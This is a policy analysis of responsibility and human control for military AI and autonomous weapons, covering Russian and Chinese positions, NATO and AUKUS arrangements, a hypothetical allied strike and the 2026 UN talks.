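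The 2025 submission calls for a way to intervene in the operation of every such weapon, including by switching it off. But the intervention may come from either a human operator or "the upper-level control system", which could itself be software. The submission lists continuous monitoring by an operator separately, among ways states could reduce risk.

Russia rejects the terms "meaningful human control", "traceability", "explainability" and "reliability" because it considers them political or subjective rather than legal concepts. Yet increased reliability is the first item on its own list of control methods. The objection to traceability matters most for accountability, because investigators need records of what a weapon detected and what its operator ordered, even if traceability is not a legal concept.

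Russia's main argument against new rules is that existing law is sufficient, a position it was already taking at the Geneva talks in 2021. It also argues that AI weapons could reduce harm to civilians because, unlike human operators, they don't suffer from stress or fatigue. The Vincennes case offers some support for this, since the crew got the altitude wrong although the ship's computer had it right. But in the Patriot shootdowns the system itself was wrong, and test results would be needed to show whether human or system error is more likely with a particular weapon.

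Russia also opposes dividing weapons into "bad" and "good", which in effect rules out China's proposal. In November 2025 a UN committee voted for urgent work on a binding instrument. China abstained, and Russia and the United States voted against. In September 2026 a Russian delegate in Geneva called the country's position "unchanged", according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' preparations for the *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*.

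#### Institutions and the 2022 concept

Russia's main military document on the subject is a concept for how its armed forces develop and use weapons with AI. European Security & Defence's *The State of Autonomy, AI & Robotics for Russia’s Ground Vehicles* (2023) reports that the defence ministry unveiled it in July 2022 and presented it at the United Nations in March 2023. The Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026) says it sets internal guidelines for human accountability, and that a national AI strategy running to 2030 reinforces them.

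Russia's defence ministry has a Department for the Development of Artificial Intelligence. In June 2023 it brought together representatives of more than 30 companies, research organisations and military bodies to discuss rules, standards and training, according to the Institute of the Information Society (2023). They also discussed software to help commanders decide how to use their troops. A ten-year defence plan that officials unveiled in 2024 has a separate section on AI, according to Defense News' *Russian defense plan kicks off separate AI development push* (2024).

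Outside analysts describe Russian practice as fairly cautious. Bendett (2023), in *Russian military debates AI development and use*, writes that Russia's defence ministry regards AI as a decision-making tool and that a human-in-the-loop approach guides its research and development. CNAS (2024), a Washington research institute, reports that the ministry expects "intellectualized" warfare to follow from today's digital systems, with AI analysing data and assisting commanders. This is close to the Chinese idea of intelligentized war.

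Russia has not committed to that caution permanently. Its UN papers do not require a human in the loop, and European Security & Defence notes that the defence ministry has not publicly explained how it intends to reduce and eventually eliminate the human role in combat.

Russia's definitions can also hide how much autonomy it already uses. In a statement to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, Russia (2025) referred to "the absence of working models" of lethal autonomous weapons. The American directive's definition of an autonomous weapon, however, includes many defensive systems that have been in service for decades. Russia could deploy one of these systems and still say that no lethal autonomous weapon exists.

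### What the drones in Ukraine show

The war in Ukraine provides better evidence about human control than about autonomous targeting. The Lieber Institute describes Russian drones that an operator steers through a fibre-optic cable, which the enemy cannot jam. The operator can see the target and abort the attack, so these drones have one of the safeguards that Russia recommends. The institute reports that Russian forces have still deliberately attacked civilians with them. It also cites United Nations and Human Rights Watch investigations that found widespread drone attacks on civilians, which may amount to crimes against humanity.

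Short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in 2025, a 120 per cent rise in civilian casualties from the previous year. The institute uses these figures to argue that AI-assisted drones have made Russia's compliance with the law worse. The figures alone can't establish this, because they cover all short-range drones, including those that a person steers all the way to the target. The institute itself writes that machine vision helps drones navigate and recognise targets, while a human commander still makes the final decision to attack.

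These attacks do not create a responsibility gap. An operator who recognises a civilian and steers a drone into her has the intent that a war crime requires. A commander who knows about such attacks and fails to stop or punish them could be liable under command responsibility. Ukrainian courts have convicted captured Russian soldiers of war crimes, and the International Criminal Court has jurisdiction over crimes committed in Ukraine even though Russia is not a member. But neither can easily get custody of suspects who stay in Russia, which is unlikely to hand them over. Russian criminal law punishes violations of IHL, so Russia could also prosecute the suspects itself.

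### Which procedures are public

The public documents allow a rough comparison of the two countries, though they contain much more about aims than about procedures:

| | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Position on new rules | Ban a narrow class and regulate the rest | No new restrictions |
| Who is responsible | Humans, as the "final subject of responsibility" | The official who assigns the mission and orders the weapon's use |
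| Who decides the form of control | Each state | Each state |
| Approval before use | Calls for risk-based tests and tiered rules, without naming an office that approves weapons | Says it reviews weapons under national procedures, without publishing results |
| Investigation after harm | Calls for an accountability mechanism, without describing one | Has criminal penalties for violations of IHL, but its UN papers describe no procedure specific to AI |

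Both countries are parties to Additional Protocol I, so both must review new weapons, and their commanders must act against violations by the forces under their control. Russia correctly points out that Article 36 doesn't specify how to carry out a review or oblige a state to share the results. It wants any exchange about reviews to be voluntary and opposes "arbitrary international oversight". The Lieber Institute finds that China reveals very little about its reviews, but adds that other major powers are also secretive about the autonomous weapons they are building.

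China's secrecy about its procedures does not prove that it lacks controls. For its nuclear forces, the white paper states that strict rules and technical safeguards prevent an accidental or unauthorised launch, and that units act on the orders of the Central Military Commission, but China does not publish the detailed procedures. The PLA may have equally firm rules for armed uncrewed vessels. The same section of the white paper argues that transparency about intentions and policies is the most useful kind, and China's papers on AI are consistent with that view.

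Publishing rules lets outsiders compare what a government does with what it promised, but it doesn't prove that the controls work. The American directive is public, yet outsiders know little about how its senior review operates. They can still criticise its waiver and its exemptions for defensive weapons, because they can read them. A Chinese or Russian exemption might be narrower or far broader, and a foreign navy planning to operate nearby would have no way to know.

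Secrecy also limits who can demand an explanation. A Russian military prosecutor or a Chinese Party body could secretly punish an officer for sinking a fishing boat. The officer would have been accountable to her superiors, but the fishermen's families might never learn that anyone had investigated. Other navies would also not learn whether the fault lay in the orders, the operator or the software.

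Both governments could disclose more without revealing how their weapons work. They could name the office that signs weapon reviews, explain which software updates require a new review, and state whether anyone outside the unit involved investigates civilian deaths. Russia already accepts voluntary exchanges on how states conduct their reviews, so it could disclose the first two without changing its position.

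## How allies divide responsibility in joint operations

Allies who fight together combine their sensors, software and weapons, but each keeps its own laws, courts and military discipline. If a joint strike kills the wrong people, there may be no single authority that can question everyone who contributed to it. NATO, the AUKUS partnership and international summits have worked on common approaches to military AI. Governments now largely agree on good practice, but they have done much less to settle who is responsible for a shared mistake.

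### One strike by three allies

Suppose a NATO naval group is guarding undersea cables. At night a Canadian uncrewed craft films a boat lowering something over its stern. A British program compares the images with earlier contacts and classifies the boat as an enemy minelayer, and an American destroyer sinks it with a missile. The boat was repairing a cable, and the five technicians aboard die. Heavy rain had blurred the Canadian images, the British developers had trained their program on very few examples of repair boats, and the American captain fired without sending her helicopter for a closer look.

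The United States is the first state to consider because its officer fired. If the captain did everything feasible to check the target, the strike may have been a lawful mistake, in which case no state breached the law. If she could easily have sent the helicopter, the United States probably failed in its duty to take precautions.

Canada and Britain might then be responsible for assisting. The relevant rule is Article 16 of the United Nations' *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). The articles are not a treaty, but the International Court of Justice has accepted this one as customary law. A state that helps another commit a wrongful act is responsible if it knows the circumstances of the act and the act would also be wrongful if the helper committed it. Under the official commentary, the helper must also intend the act to happen, according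 to the Nuhanovic Foundation's *Article 16 Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*. The help must contribute significantly to the act but need not be essential, and the helper is responsible only for its own conduct.

The images and the program contributed significantly to the sinking. But neither Canada nor Britain knew that the captain would skip the check, so Article 16 almost certainly does not cover either country's help. The article fits deliberate help, such as sending bombs to a government that openly attacks hospitals, much better than a mistake nobody foresaw.

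This would change if British liaison officers reported that American crews had sunk two more civilian boats by firing on the program's classification alone, and Britain sent the next software update anyway. Moynihan (2016), in *Aiding and Assisting*, a study for the London institute Chatham House, argues that a government cannot avoid responsibility by deliberately ignoring credible evidence of illegality. On that view, Britain would have the knowledge that Article 16 requires, though lawyers could still dispute whether it intended the next sinking.

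This general rule applies alongside specific rules in IHL and human rights law, as Just Security explains. For example, a British officer who helps to plan the attack has her own duty to take precautions. If she says nothing despite knowing that the program confuses repair boats with minelayers, Britain may itself be in breach, whatever the Americans did.

Allies have also joined different treaties. Britain and Canada belong to the convention that bans cluster munitions, but the United States does not. If American forces use these weapons in an otherwise lawful attack, they commit no wrongful act, so Article 16 does not apply to the allies who helped. Britain and Canada must still follow the convention, which restricts assistance but allows joint operations with states outside it. A treaty on autonomous weapons that only some allies joined would raise the same problem.

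### Orders, caveats and reviews

A Dutch commodore might command the group. NATO members normally give such a commander operational control, the authority to direct forces for particular missions, usually within limits of function, time or place. The members keep what NATO's glossary calls full command, which covers every aspect of operations and administration and exists only within national forces. The commodore can therefore send the destroyer to guard a cable, but he can't discipline its captain, and the US government can withdraw the ship. After the strike, the US Navy would investigate the captain, Canada its operators, Britain its project team and the Netherlands its commodore. Each inquiry would depend on the other three governments for evidence.

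NATO's governing council approves rules of engagement for an operation, and members can add caveats that further restrict their own forces. Britain might require a person to confirm the program's classification against a second source before any attack. That caveat would bind the captain of a British frigate, but not the American captain who received the same classification over the network. To bind her too, Britain would have to make the requirement a condition of supplying the program, and the United States would have to accept it.

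Weapon reviews also divide by country. American lawyers would have reviewed the missile, perhaps assuming that American sensors and crews would choose its targets. British officials would have rated the program for the harm it could do. Canada might have treated its craft as surveillance equipment that needed no weapon review. Each country could be right about its own part without anyone having examined the combination that sank the boat. When Britain connects systems from its own army and navy, a British minister can order someone to close a similar gap, but no minister has that power over all three countries.

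In June 2015 Dutch F-16s in the American-led coalition bombed an Islamic State bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq. The explosives inside blew up, destroyed much of the neighbourhood and killed at least 70 civilians. A Dutch commission of inquiry reported in 2025 that the Netherlands had relied on American intelligence and had little ability to check it. A Dutch officer could veto missions by Dutch aircraft, but the veto was of little use without independent information. The Dutch parliament could question Dutch ministers afterwards, but it had no power over the American analysts.

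### NATO's principles and the board behind them

NATO defence ministers agreed the alliance's first AI strategy on 21 October 2021, NATO (2021) announced. Paganini (2021), in *NATO releases its first strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, sets out its six principles of responsible use, which mean roughly the following:

- Lawfulness: forces develop and use AI in accordance with national and international law.
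- Responsibility and accountability: people apply appropriate judgment and care, and there is clear human responsibility.
- Explainability and traceability: the right people can understand an application and review how others built it.
- Reliability: each application has defined uses, and someone tests it for those uses throughout its life.
- Governability: people can detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off.
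- Bias mitigation: developers take steps to reduce unintended bias.

The United States, Britain and Canada could each say they had followed all six principles in the cable-boat strike. The second principle calls for clear human responsibility, but it does not require allies to agree in advance which country's officer has it.

NATO's revised strategy of July 2024 keeps the principles and puts more weight on speed, generative AI and making systems work together. It also lists accountability in human-machine teams as an issue that still needs attention. Its intended outcomes include standards, assessment templates and the main elements of an alliance-wide testing network. The network would use the test centres of DIANA, NATO's programme for supporting defence start-ups, which had 182 centres in 28 countries by March 2024. A separate plan aims to give allies clear ways to introduce autonomous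 systems in line with the same principles.

The Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, which ministers endorsed in October 2022, turns the principles into standards. Each member country nominates one expert, who may come from government, universities, companies or civil society. Project leaders inside NATO periodically assess their own compliance with the principles. Member countries can choose whether to use the board's tools, and the board must avoid raising "unnecessary barriers" to adopting AI quickly.

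The main task of NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board is to develop a certification standard. NATO describes this as a process standard, so it would check how a team develops and manages an application. A team could record its data sources, train its users and pass, even if its program still confused repair boats with minelayers. The standard would therefore be less useful to a ship's captain, though a good process does make such errors easier to find.

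The board began work on an AI certification standard in February 2023 and was due to finish it by the end of that year, according to Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023). The timeline in NATO's *Innovation and technology* (2026), updated on 30 November 2026, lists the start of the work but no completed standard, though NATO may have one that it has not announced. McDermid also writes in *Encoded Bias* that NATO still has no overarching standard for monitoring whether military AI meets the principle on bias.

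### What NATO required of Maven

NATO has bought a version of Maven, the American targeting software. Its communications agency, NCIA, completed the purchase from Palantir on 25 March 2025, six months after NATO outlined its requirements. NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025) says the system will improve targeting and planning and speed up decisions. The announcement mentions no certificate, test threshold or rule on human approval, though the contract may contain some.

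The Maven Smart System reached full operational capability with NATO on 22 June 2026. *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that it had met all the requirements of Allied Command Operations, which runs NATO's military operations, and earned full security accreditation. Accreditation shows that the system can protect classified information, but not how often it suggests the wrong building or how often staff notice.

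NATO has been clearer about ownership than the Pentagon and Palantir were after the strike on the school at Minab. In SIGNAL Media's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*, the eight-person team behind the system, led by two US Army officers, said that NATO owns its data and controls all software updates. A Palantir employee said that NATO also owns the software and that its personnel operate it. If they are right, NATO would struggle to blame its supplier for an untested update.

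The system can also enforce some national caveats automatically. If a country supplies an image marked "not for targeting", a tag keeps it out of the targeting screens, which is better than asking 10,000 users to remember the restriction. But even if Canada tags its image of the cable boat, the British program could still use that image to produce a new record labelling the boat a "minelayer". Unless the new record inherits the tag, the captain will see a conclusion based on evidence she was not supposed to use for targeting.

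NATO staff operate the software, but only their own countries can court-martial them. If an Italian analyst in a NATO headquarters approved a bad target, NATO could remove her from the job, and Italy would decide whether to punish her. Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, the team's chief of AI, expects machines to pass data directly to each other, with people involved only "when they have to". That would make it harder to trace a bad target to the analyst responsible.

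NATO may test its next large system, a new air command system, more thoroughly. It has awarded contracts to Anduril, Palantir and the French company Athea. NCIA's *NATO accelerates transformation of air command and control with key contract awards* says that each company will install its product in NATO's own environment for evaluation against operational requirements. This lets NATO compare the products under the same conditions. If one requirement set a maximum rate of false hostile classifications, the evaluation would also produce the evidence that an investigator needs.

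### AUKUS and shared control of machines

Australia, Britain and the United States announced AUKUS in September 2021, mainly to provide Australia with nuclear-powered submarines. A second part covers other technology, including AI and uncrewed systems. AUKUS has no joint command, so each country commands its own forces in trials, even when their machines work as one group.

The first AI trial took place at Upavon in southern England in April 2023. Drones and ground vehicles from the three countries searched together for military targets such as tanks. Engineers exchanged AI models between countries and retrained them while the drones were flying. In a trial in South Australia later that year, engineers exposed robotic ground vehicles to jamming and other electronic attacks.

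In December 2023 the partners said they would use common algorithms on maritime patrol aircraft to process data from each country's sonobuoys, floating sensors that listen for submarines. They then began Maritime Big Play, a series of exercises in which they operate uncrewed vessels together and share what the vessels detect. In 2025 operators in Australia controlled the Royal Navy's experimental uncrewed submarine Excalibur, which was in British waters more than 10,000 miles away.

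The submarine Excalibur carried no weapons, but it could have hit a fishing boat. Under Article 6 of the Centre for International Law's *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, a state is responsible for the acts of an official whom another state has placed at its disposal. If Australia had lent the Royal Navy a sailor to steer the submarine, Britain would have been responsible for her mistakes. Australia might have been responsible too if she still took orders from its navy. Before each voyage, the partners should therefore record whose orders a remote operator follows and who can order the vessel to stop.

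Retraining a model in flight is harder to fit into national rules. Suppose Britain tests a model, Australian engineers retrain it during an exercise and an American drone runs the result. Britain's test results then apply to an older model. Under Australian policy an Accountable Officer is responsible for the function, and under Directive 3000.09 a substantial change to an autonomous weapon requires new approvals. The consequences are minor in an unarmed trial, but in combat the three countries would need to agree who could reject a retrained model in the minutes before a drone used it.

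American export rules also restricted sharing, because test data and software can count as controlled technology. Since September 2024, an exemption has let approved organisations in the three countries exchange much of it without separate licences. Some technology remains excluded, so an Australian investigator may still not get everything an American developer knows.

### The Political Declaration and the summits

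In February 2023 the United States launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, and that November it revised the text to contain ten measures. The voluntary declaration calls for a "responsible human chain of command and control", senior oversight of high-consequence systems, trained personnel and rigorous testing, but it doesn't require a person to approve each target. CNAS's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024) describes it as neither a binding treaty nor a detailed framework for regulation.

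Under one measure that would matter a great deal in the cable-boat case, states should build military AI with methods, data and documents that "their relevant defense personnel" can audit. This means each state's own personnel, so Britain could comply fully and still refuse to show Canadian investigators its training data.

Vergun's *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries* reported that 47 states had endorsed the declaration by late November 2023. They included Australia, Britain, Canada, France and Japan. The South China Morning Post's *US-led AI declaration responsible military use sees 45 countries join, not China* noted that China had not joined. Russia had not joined either.

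A separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) includes companies and researchers as well as governments. More than 50 countries backed the text from the first summit and more than 60 backed the text from the second, according to RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore. Support fell at the third summit in February 2026, when only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the text on the day, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. A later list in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) names 45 countries.

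| Text | Endorsements | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, The Hague, February 2023 | More than 50 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Political Declaration, November 2023 | 47 that month | Led it | Did not endorse |
| Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | More than 60 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| Pathways to Action, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 at the summit, later 45 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

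The Spanish list includes 24 of NATO's 32 members. The United States, Poland, Slovakia, the three Baltic states, Montenegro and North Macedonia are absent. Britain and Australia endorsed the text, so they have made a commitment that the United States, their AUKUS partner, has not. Delegates told Reuters that tension between Washington and its European allies had made some countries reluctant to sign joint agreements. A country's absence may therefore have more to do with diplomacy than with how its navy tests software.

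REAIM (2026) is the most practical of the four texts. It recommends clear chains of command for each operation and for the other stages of a system's life, with individual responsibility at each. It also recommends audit trails, incident reports, digital forensics and a clear process for investigations. It explicitly covers decision-support software, and recommends that governments consider operators' training and fatigue when deciding how closely people should be involved. But it only invites states to do these things. Its passage on sharing information covers policies and review methods, "where consistent with national security", and doesn't commit any state to share an inquiry's evidence with an ally.

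### Why the same principles produce different thresholds

Shared principles give allies a common vocabulary. A Canadian officer can ask a British project team how its program meets the reliability principle, and the team will know what she means. But the principles set no numerical thresholds and don't require human approval at any particular point. French forces could refuse a weapon that rewrites its own limits, while an American reviewer might ask whether its operators could exercise appropriate judgment, and both countries would say they were applying NATO's principle of governability.

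Test results also don't always transfer from one ally to another. Suppose the British program correctly recognises 90 per cent of minelayers and wrongly flags 10 per cent of civilian boats. Britain tests it on 1,000 boats, half of them minelayers. The program flags 450 minelayers and 50 civilian boats, so nine out of ten warnings are right. The Americans use it in waters where only 10 boats in 1,000 are minelayers. It flags nine of those and 99 civilian boats, so more than nine out of ten warnings are wrong. The program's error rates are the same in both places, but a British certificate that said "90 per cent" would badly mislead the American captain about how many warnings to trust.

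Major General Paul Lynch, a senior NATO intelligence official, raised a related problem in May 2026. In his example, two countries train separate models on their own images, and the models produce contradictory reports for one NATO commander, who needs to know which to use and how much confidence to place in it. Nearly five years after NATO adopted its principles, commanders still had no agreed way to compare two allies' models. In *NATO needs policies, standards for sharing AI-enhanced geospatial intel* (Breaking Defense, 2026), Lynch says allies need agreed standards for training and documenting models, labelling their output and setting usable levels of confidence. He expects it to become clear over the next three years whether allies can set those standards before the technology outpaces them.

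### Whether to share testing and certification

Shared testing would help smaller allies that can't afford their own laboratories. Navies that pooled their records would also find more faults, just as a central Canadian office could spot a pattern across several frigates. Allies already follow common standards in air defence, without which their systems would be hard to connect. Some shared testing of uncrewed systems has begun at a NATO range in Latvia, which ran its first campaign in March 2026.

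Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that armed forces are adopting AI faster than they test it. Allies could help close that gap by pooling their testers. These testers could also apply the same tests to every supplier, which may reassure governments worried about relying on American software. ECFR's *NATO's digital arsenal* describes allies' fears that this reliance will raise costs and limit their sovereignty.

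Shared certification is riskier. If one certificate let a system into 32 armed forces, a mistake by one laboratory would affect all of them, and each government could say that another had done the checking. Members would also have to agree on a pass mark. Probably either the strictest country would have to accept more errors than its law or public would tolerate, or the others would have to wait while it refused. A certificate could go out of date within weeks if the supplier kept updating the software. Some of the most useful evidence, such as how a program performs against a particular enemy submarine, is too secret for many allies to share.

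The best arrangement is for allies to share test evidence and leave approval to each country. They could agree on a standard test report that gives the software version, the test conditions, the mixture of targets and the errors that human operators failed to catch. Each country would then decide whether the results met its own legal requirements and suited its mission, and name the official who accepted them. Some work would be duplicated, but this would prevent a country from treating an ally's certificate as its own decision.

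In the cable-boat case, a report showing that the British program often mistook repair boats for minelayers would have given the American captain a specific reason to send her helicopter. If she had fired anyway, investigators in all three countries would have known what she had been told.

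## What states agreed at the United Nations talks in 2026

In September 2026, 128 states, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on a non-binding text about how armed forces should control autonomous weapons and take responsibility for them. In November they gave themselves two more years to develop it into an international instrument, without deciding whether that instrument will be legally binding. Much of the text repeats existing law. The newer parts, on limiting the weapons and preparing the people who use them, are mostly worded as what states "should" do.

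### The expert group and its consensus rule

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty with protocols on particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2023 its members told their expert group to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", according to a document from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2025). An element is a clause that could later go into a treaty, a political declaration or a handbook, and the mandate deliberately left open which.

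Consensus means that any member can block a text by objecting, so the most reluctant governments largely decide how strong it is. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament organisation, reported that in September 2025 Brazil declared on behalf of 42 states that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft. By August 2026 the number had passed 70, including 66 members of the convention, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026). Those 66 are just over half of the convention's 128 members, enough to win a vote but far short of consensus. On the last day of the talks, Le Poidevin (2026) reported that opposition from the United States and Russia might prevent any agreement.

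### Which weapons the text covers

The expert group's December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still fits this description if its target's characteristics are set in advance, so the hypothetical American patrol vessel fits it too.

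The American review process might treat a group of armed vessels separately from the program that sends them targets. The word "combination" in the draft's description would help with this gap, because the vessels and the program would probably count as one autonomous weapon.

By 4 September the description depended explicitly on what a weapon "is capable of". The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, said the group had considered and rejected versions based on a weapon's purpose or primary function, according to an automatic UN transcript. This wording is broader than the US approach, which depends partly on how the military intends to use a weapon. It would also cover older defensive systems with an automatic firing mode, which makes it harder for a government to say that no such weapons exist yet.

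The new wording also refers to a "specific group of targets", an idea similar to one in Directive 3000.09. The chair explained that this means a group chosen by the people planning or carrying out the attack, such as a particular formation. A class of targets from which the machine selects doesn't qualify. This clarifies the status of the patrol vessel, but not that of a drone swarm sent against a formation of tanks that scatters before the swarm arrives. States also remain free to change the description later.

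### Which duties are "must" and which are "should"

"Must" in these texts generally marks duties that states already have, while "should" marks good practice. The table compares the December draft with the September changes reported by the chair, delegates and Human Rights Watch. Negotiators kept revising the text until late on 4 September, so some wording may have changed again before they adopted it.

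| Matter | December 2025 draft | Reported changes by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment and control | "Is needed"; states should ensure it through a list of measures | Reworded as "control and human judgment"; the reference to ethics removed |
| Responsible chain of command | Should, as a control measure; must, as part of ensuring individual accountability | Still in the draft of 3 September |
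| Legal reviews of weapons | Should | Must, within each state's existing obligations |
| No manufacture or transfer of weapons that cannot be used lawfully | Shall | Removed |
| No transfer of responsibility to machines | Stated as a fact about the law | None reported |
| Individual accountability | Must | None reported |
| Understandable interfaces, guidance and training | Should | None reported |
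| Investigation of possible violations of IHL | Must | Probably shortened |

The change on legal reviews strengthened the text, at least on paper, but removing the clause on manufacture weakened it. According to a United Nations (2026) transcript, the chair explained on 3 September that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already had. He cut the whole clause and left the matter to possible future negotiations.

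#### Human judgment and control

The December draft lists five ways in which states should ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control":

- Operate the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing legal obligations and due regard for ethical considerations.
- Limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, so that those responsible can adequately anticipate and control the effects.
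- Prevent the weapon from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention, including through learning during the mission.
- Make sure that people can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it can destroy or disable itself.
- Keep the weapon within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects.

A government that took the fifth measure literally would not send a drone to hunt individual fighters, because a soldier is not an object. It could still attack a crewed missile boat.

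In the September phrase "control and human judgment", the word "human" applies only to judgment. It would matter if the phrase allowed control by software, because Russia has argued in another paper that a higher-level control system could intervene in a weapon's operation. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece told the meeting that it preferred the earlier wording but could accept the new phrase because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control. That clarification probably makes the change less important than it looks.

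#### Chain of command and accountability

The December draft says states "should" have a responsible chain of command to keep a weapon under control, and "must" have one to ensure individual accountability. It is hard to see how a navy could have a chain of command for accountability but not for control. On 3 September, Armenia welcomed the fact that the chair's revised draft still included a responsible human chain of command.

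Section V of the draft says that states, parties to a conflict and individuals remain responsible for their decisions, because nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. This largely repeats the 2019 principles. Stop Killer Robots welcomed the clause in *Box V* (2026), its statement to the March session. The clause prevents a commander from blaming the software, but doesn't establish whether she or the official who approved the software should be held responsible.

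Under section V of the draft, states "must" ensure individual accountability, but they only "should" provide training, guidance and understandable interfaces. If a navy doesn't explain to the lieutenant supervising three vessels what her console's alerts mean, it has failed to follow good practice, but she remains accountable for her decisions. A fairer text would use "must" for both, because she can't reasonably answer for decisions she was never taught to make. Other law or the navy's own rules may require it to train her, but the draft does not make her accountability depend on that training.

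The duty to investigate covers only incidents that may involve violations of IHL, so it would not apply to a purely accidental collision in peacetime. It requires "effective internal mechanisms", which lets each force investigate itself. On 3 September the chair said he had reduced one paragraph to its essence to avoid interfering in states' internal matters. He was probably referring to this duty.

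### What the United States and Russia removed

In late September the Washington Post reported that the United States and Russia had forced important safeguards out of the text. *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, an account of the report by the Indian news agency IANS, describes nearly 15 hours of revision on the final day, closed to outside observers. The Post relied on three people familiar with the talks and on documents it had seen. Neither government answered its questions. The December draft supports the Post's three main claims to different degrees.

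According to the Post, the United States and Russia removed language requiring weapons to work in a "predictable" and "reliable" way. Neither word appears in the December draft, but the chair circulated three further versions between June and September (UNODA 2026), and on 3 September Armenia welcomed the reliability safeguards in the latest one. States therefore seem to have added at least the reliability language during 2026 and removed it within months.

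The December draft prohibited using a weapon whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires. This covers part of what "predictable" means but barely addresses reliability. For example, a commander may know that a vessel will attack only small boats in one strait, but not how often it will pick the wrong boat.

The claim about ethics is easier to confirm because the December draft asked for "due regard for ethical considerations", although only as a recommendation, using the word "should".

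The third claim is that the text would have required people to review targets identified by AI before an attack. The December draft did not require this. It asked for a human assessment of legal obligations, particularly concerning the effects of the functions that identify, select and engage targets. During the final week, Human Rights Watch (2026) described a similar provision in the newer draft, under which the chain of command would ensure that a human could assess legal compliance. An officer could make that assessment once, before launch, for every boat the vessel might meet. If this was the deleted provision, its loss matters, but it would not have required anyone to review each target.

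According to Human Rights Watch, as reported by IANS, the final report also dropped references to explainability, traceability, and the design and development of the weapons. The December draft didn't mention explainability or traceability either, but it did require states to take its prohibitions and measures into account in "design, development, and use". Removing that clause may be the most important of these changes for responsibility, because the text is now less useful to an investigator whose evidence points to the people who built the software.

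### Whether existing law is enough

Austria accepted the report but was disappointed with it. Its delegate told a meeting the following week that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes "at last minute" and that important paragraphs were gone, according to another United Nations transcript. Austria still wanted to turn the remaining elements into a protocol. It argued that separate national interpretations could undermine the law and that "another deliberative mandate" would not resolve the outstanding disputes. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) concluded that the text did not reflect all the progress made but was good enough to start negotiations.

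Hours before the group adopted the report, Turkey stated for the record that the references to control and human judgment create no legal standard beyond existing international humanitarian law and do not require constant, direct human control. It read each "must" in the report as an existing duty that binds a state only as far as that state has already accepted it. Turkey is not a party to Additional Protocol I, so on this reading the "must" on legal reviews does not place it under the duty in Article 36 of that protocol. Turkey also opposed using the group's work as a step towards a binding treaty.

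Russia welcomed the group's consensus on a report and repeated its view that existing law fully applies and that there is no convincing case for new restrictions. The United States proposed a non-binding code of conduct in 2021 as an alternative to a treaty, and it still opposes binding rules.

The states that say existing law is enough have a point about the prohibitions. Existing law already bans weapons that cannot be directed at a military target, and attacks on civilians with any weapon, so a treaty that only repeated this would add little. But existing law does not specify how many attacks a machine may carry out before someone checks it, or what its operator must understand. Each state has been left to answer those questions itself, and the resulting national rules differ widely and are often secret. The case for relying on existing law would be stronger if the states making it published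 how they apply that law.

### The mandate agreed in November

The convention's members met again in Geneva from 16 to 20 November for their Seventh Review Conference, an event held every five years. Campaigners wanted the conference to give negotiators one year to write a protocol, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed starting negotiations on a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026).

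Early on Saturday 21 November, the conference agreed that an expert group would spend two years developing an instrument on autonomous weapons. The members chose the word "develop" because some delegations had objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The group will also recommend what legal force the instrument should have, and may recommend a binding protocol. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The UN secretary-general had wanted one by the end of 2026.

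The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity. It wants a binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target people, with restrictions on the rest. It pointed out that in October 163 states had called for negotiations by backing a resolution in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", and its executive director warned that delaying a binding instrument would put civilians at risk.

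The new mandate improves on the previous one because the group must now produce an instrument rather than just elements of one. But the members still work by consensus, so a state that objected to the word "negotiate" in 2026 can block a binding protocol in 2028.

The 163 states could negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as governments did with anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Those treaties changed the behaviour of many armed forces, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither. A separate treaty on autonomous weapons could be much stricter than anything the CCW produces, but it would probably not bind the countries whose weapons worry its supporters most. Russia has called discussion in other forums counterproductive.

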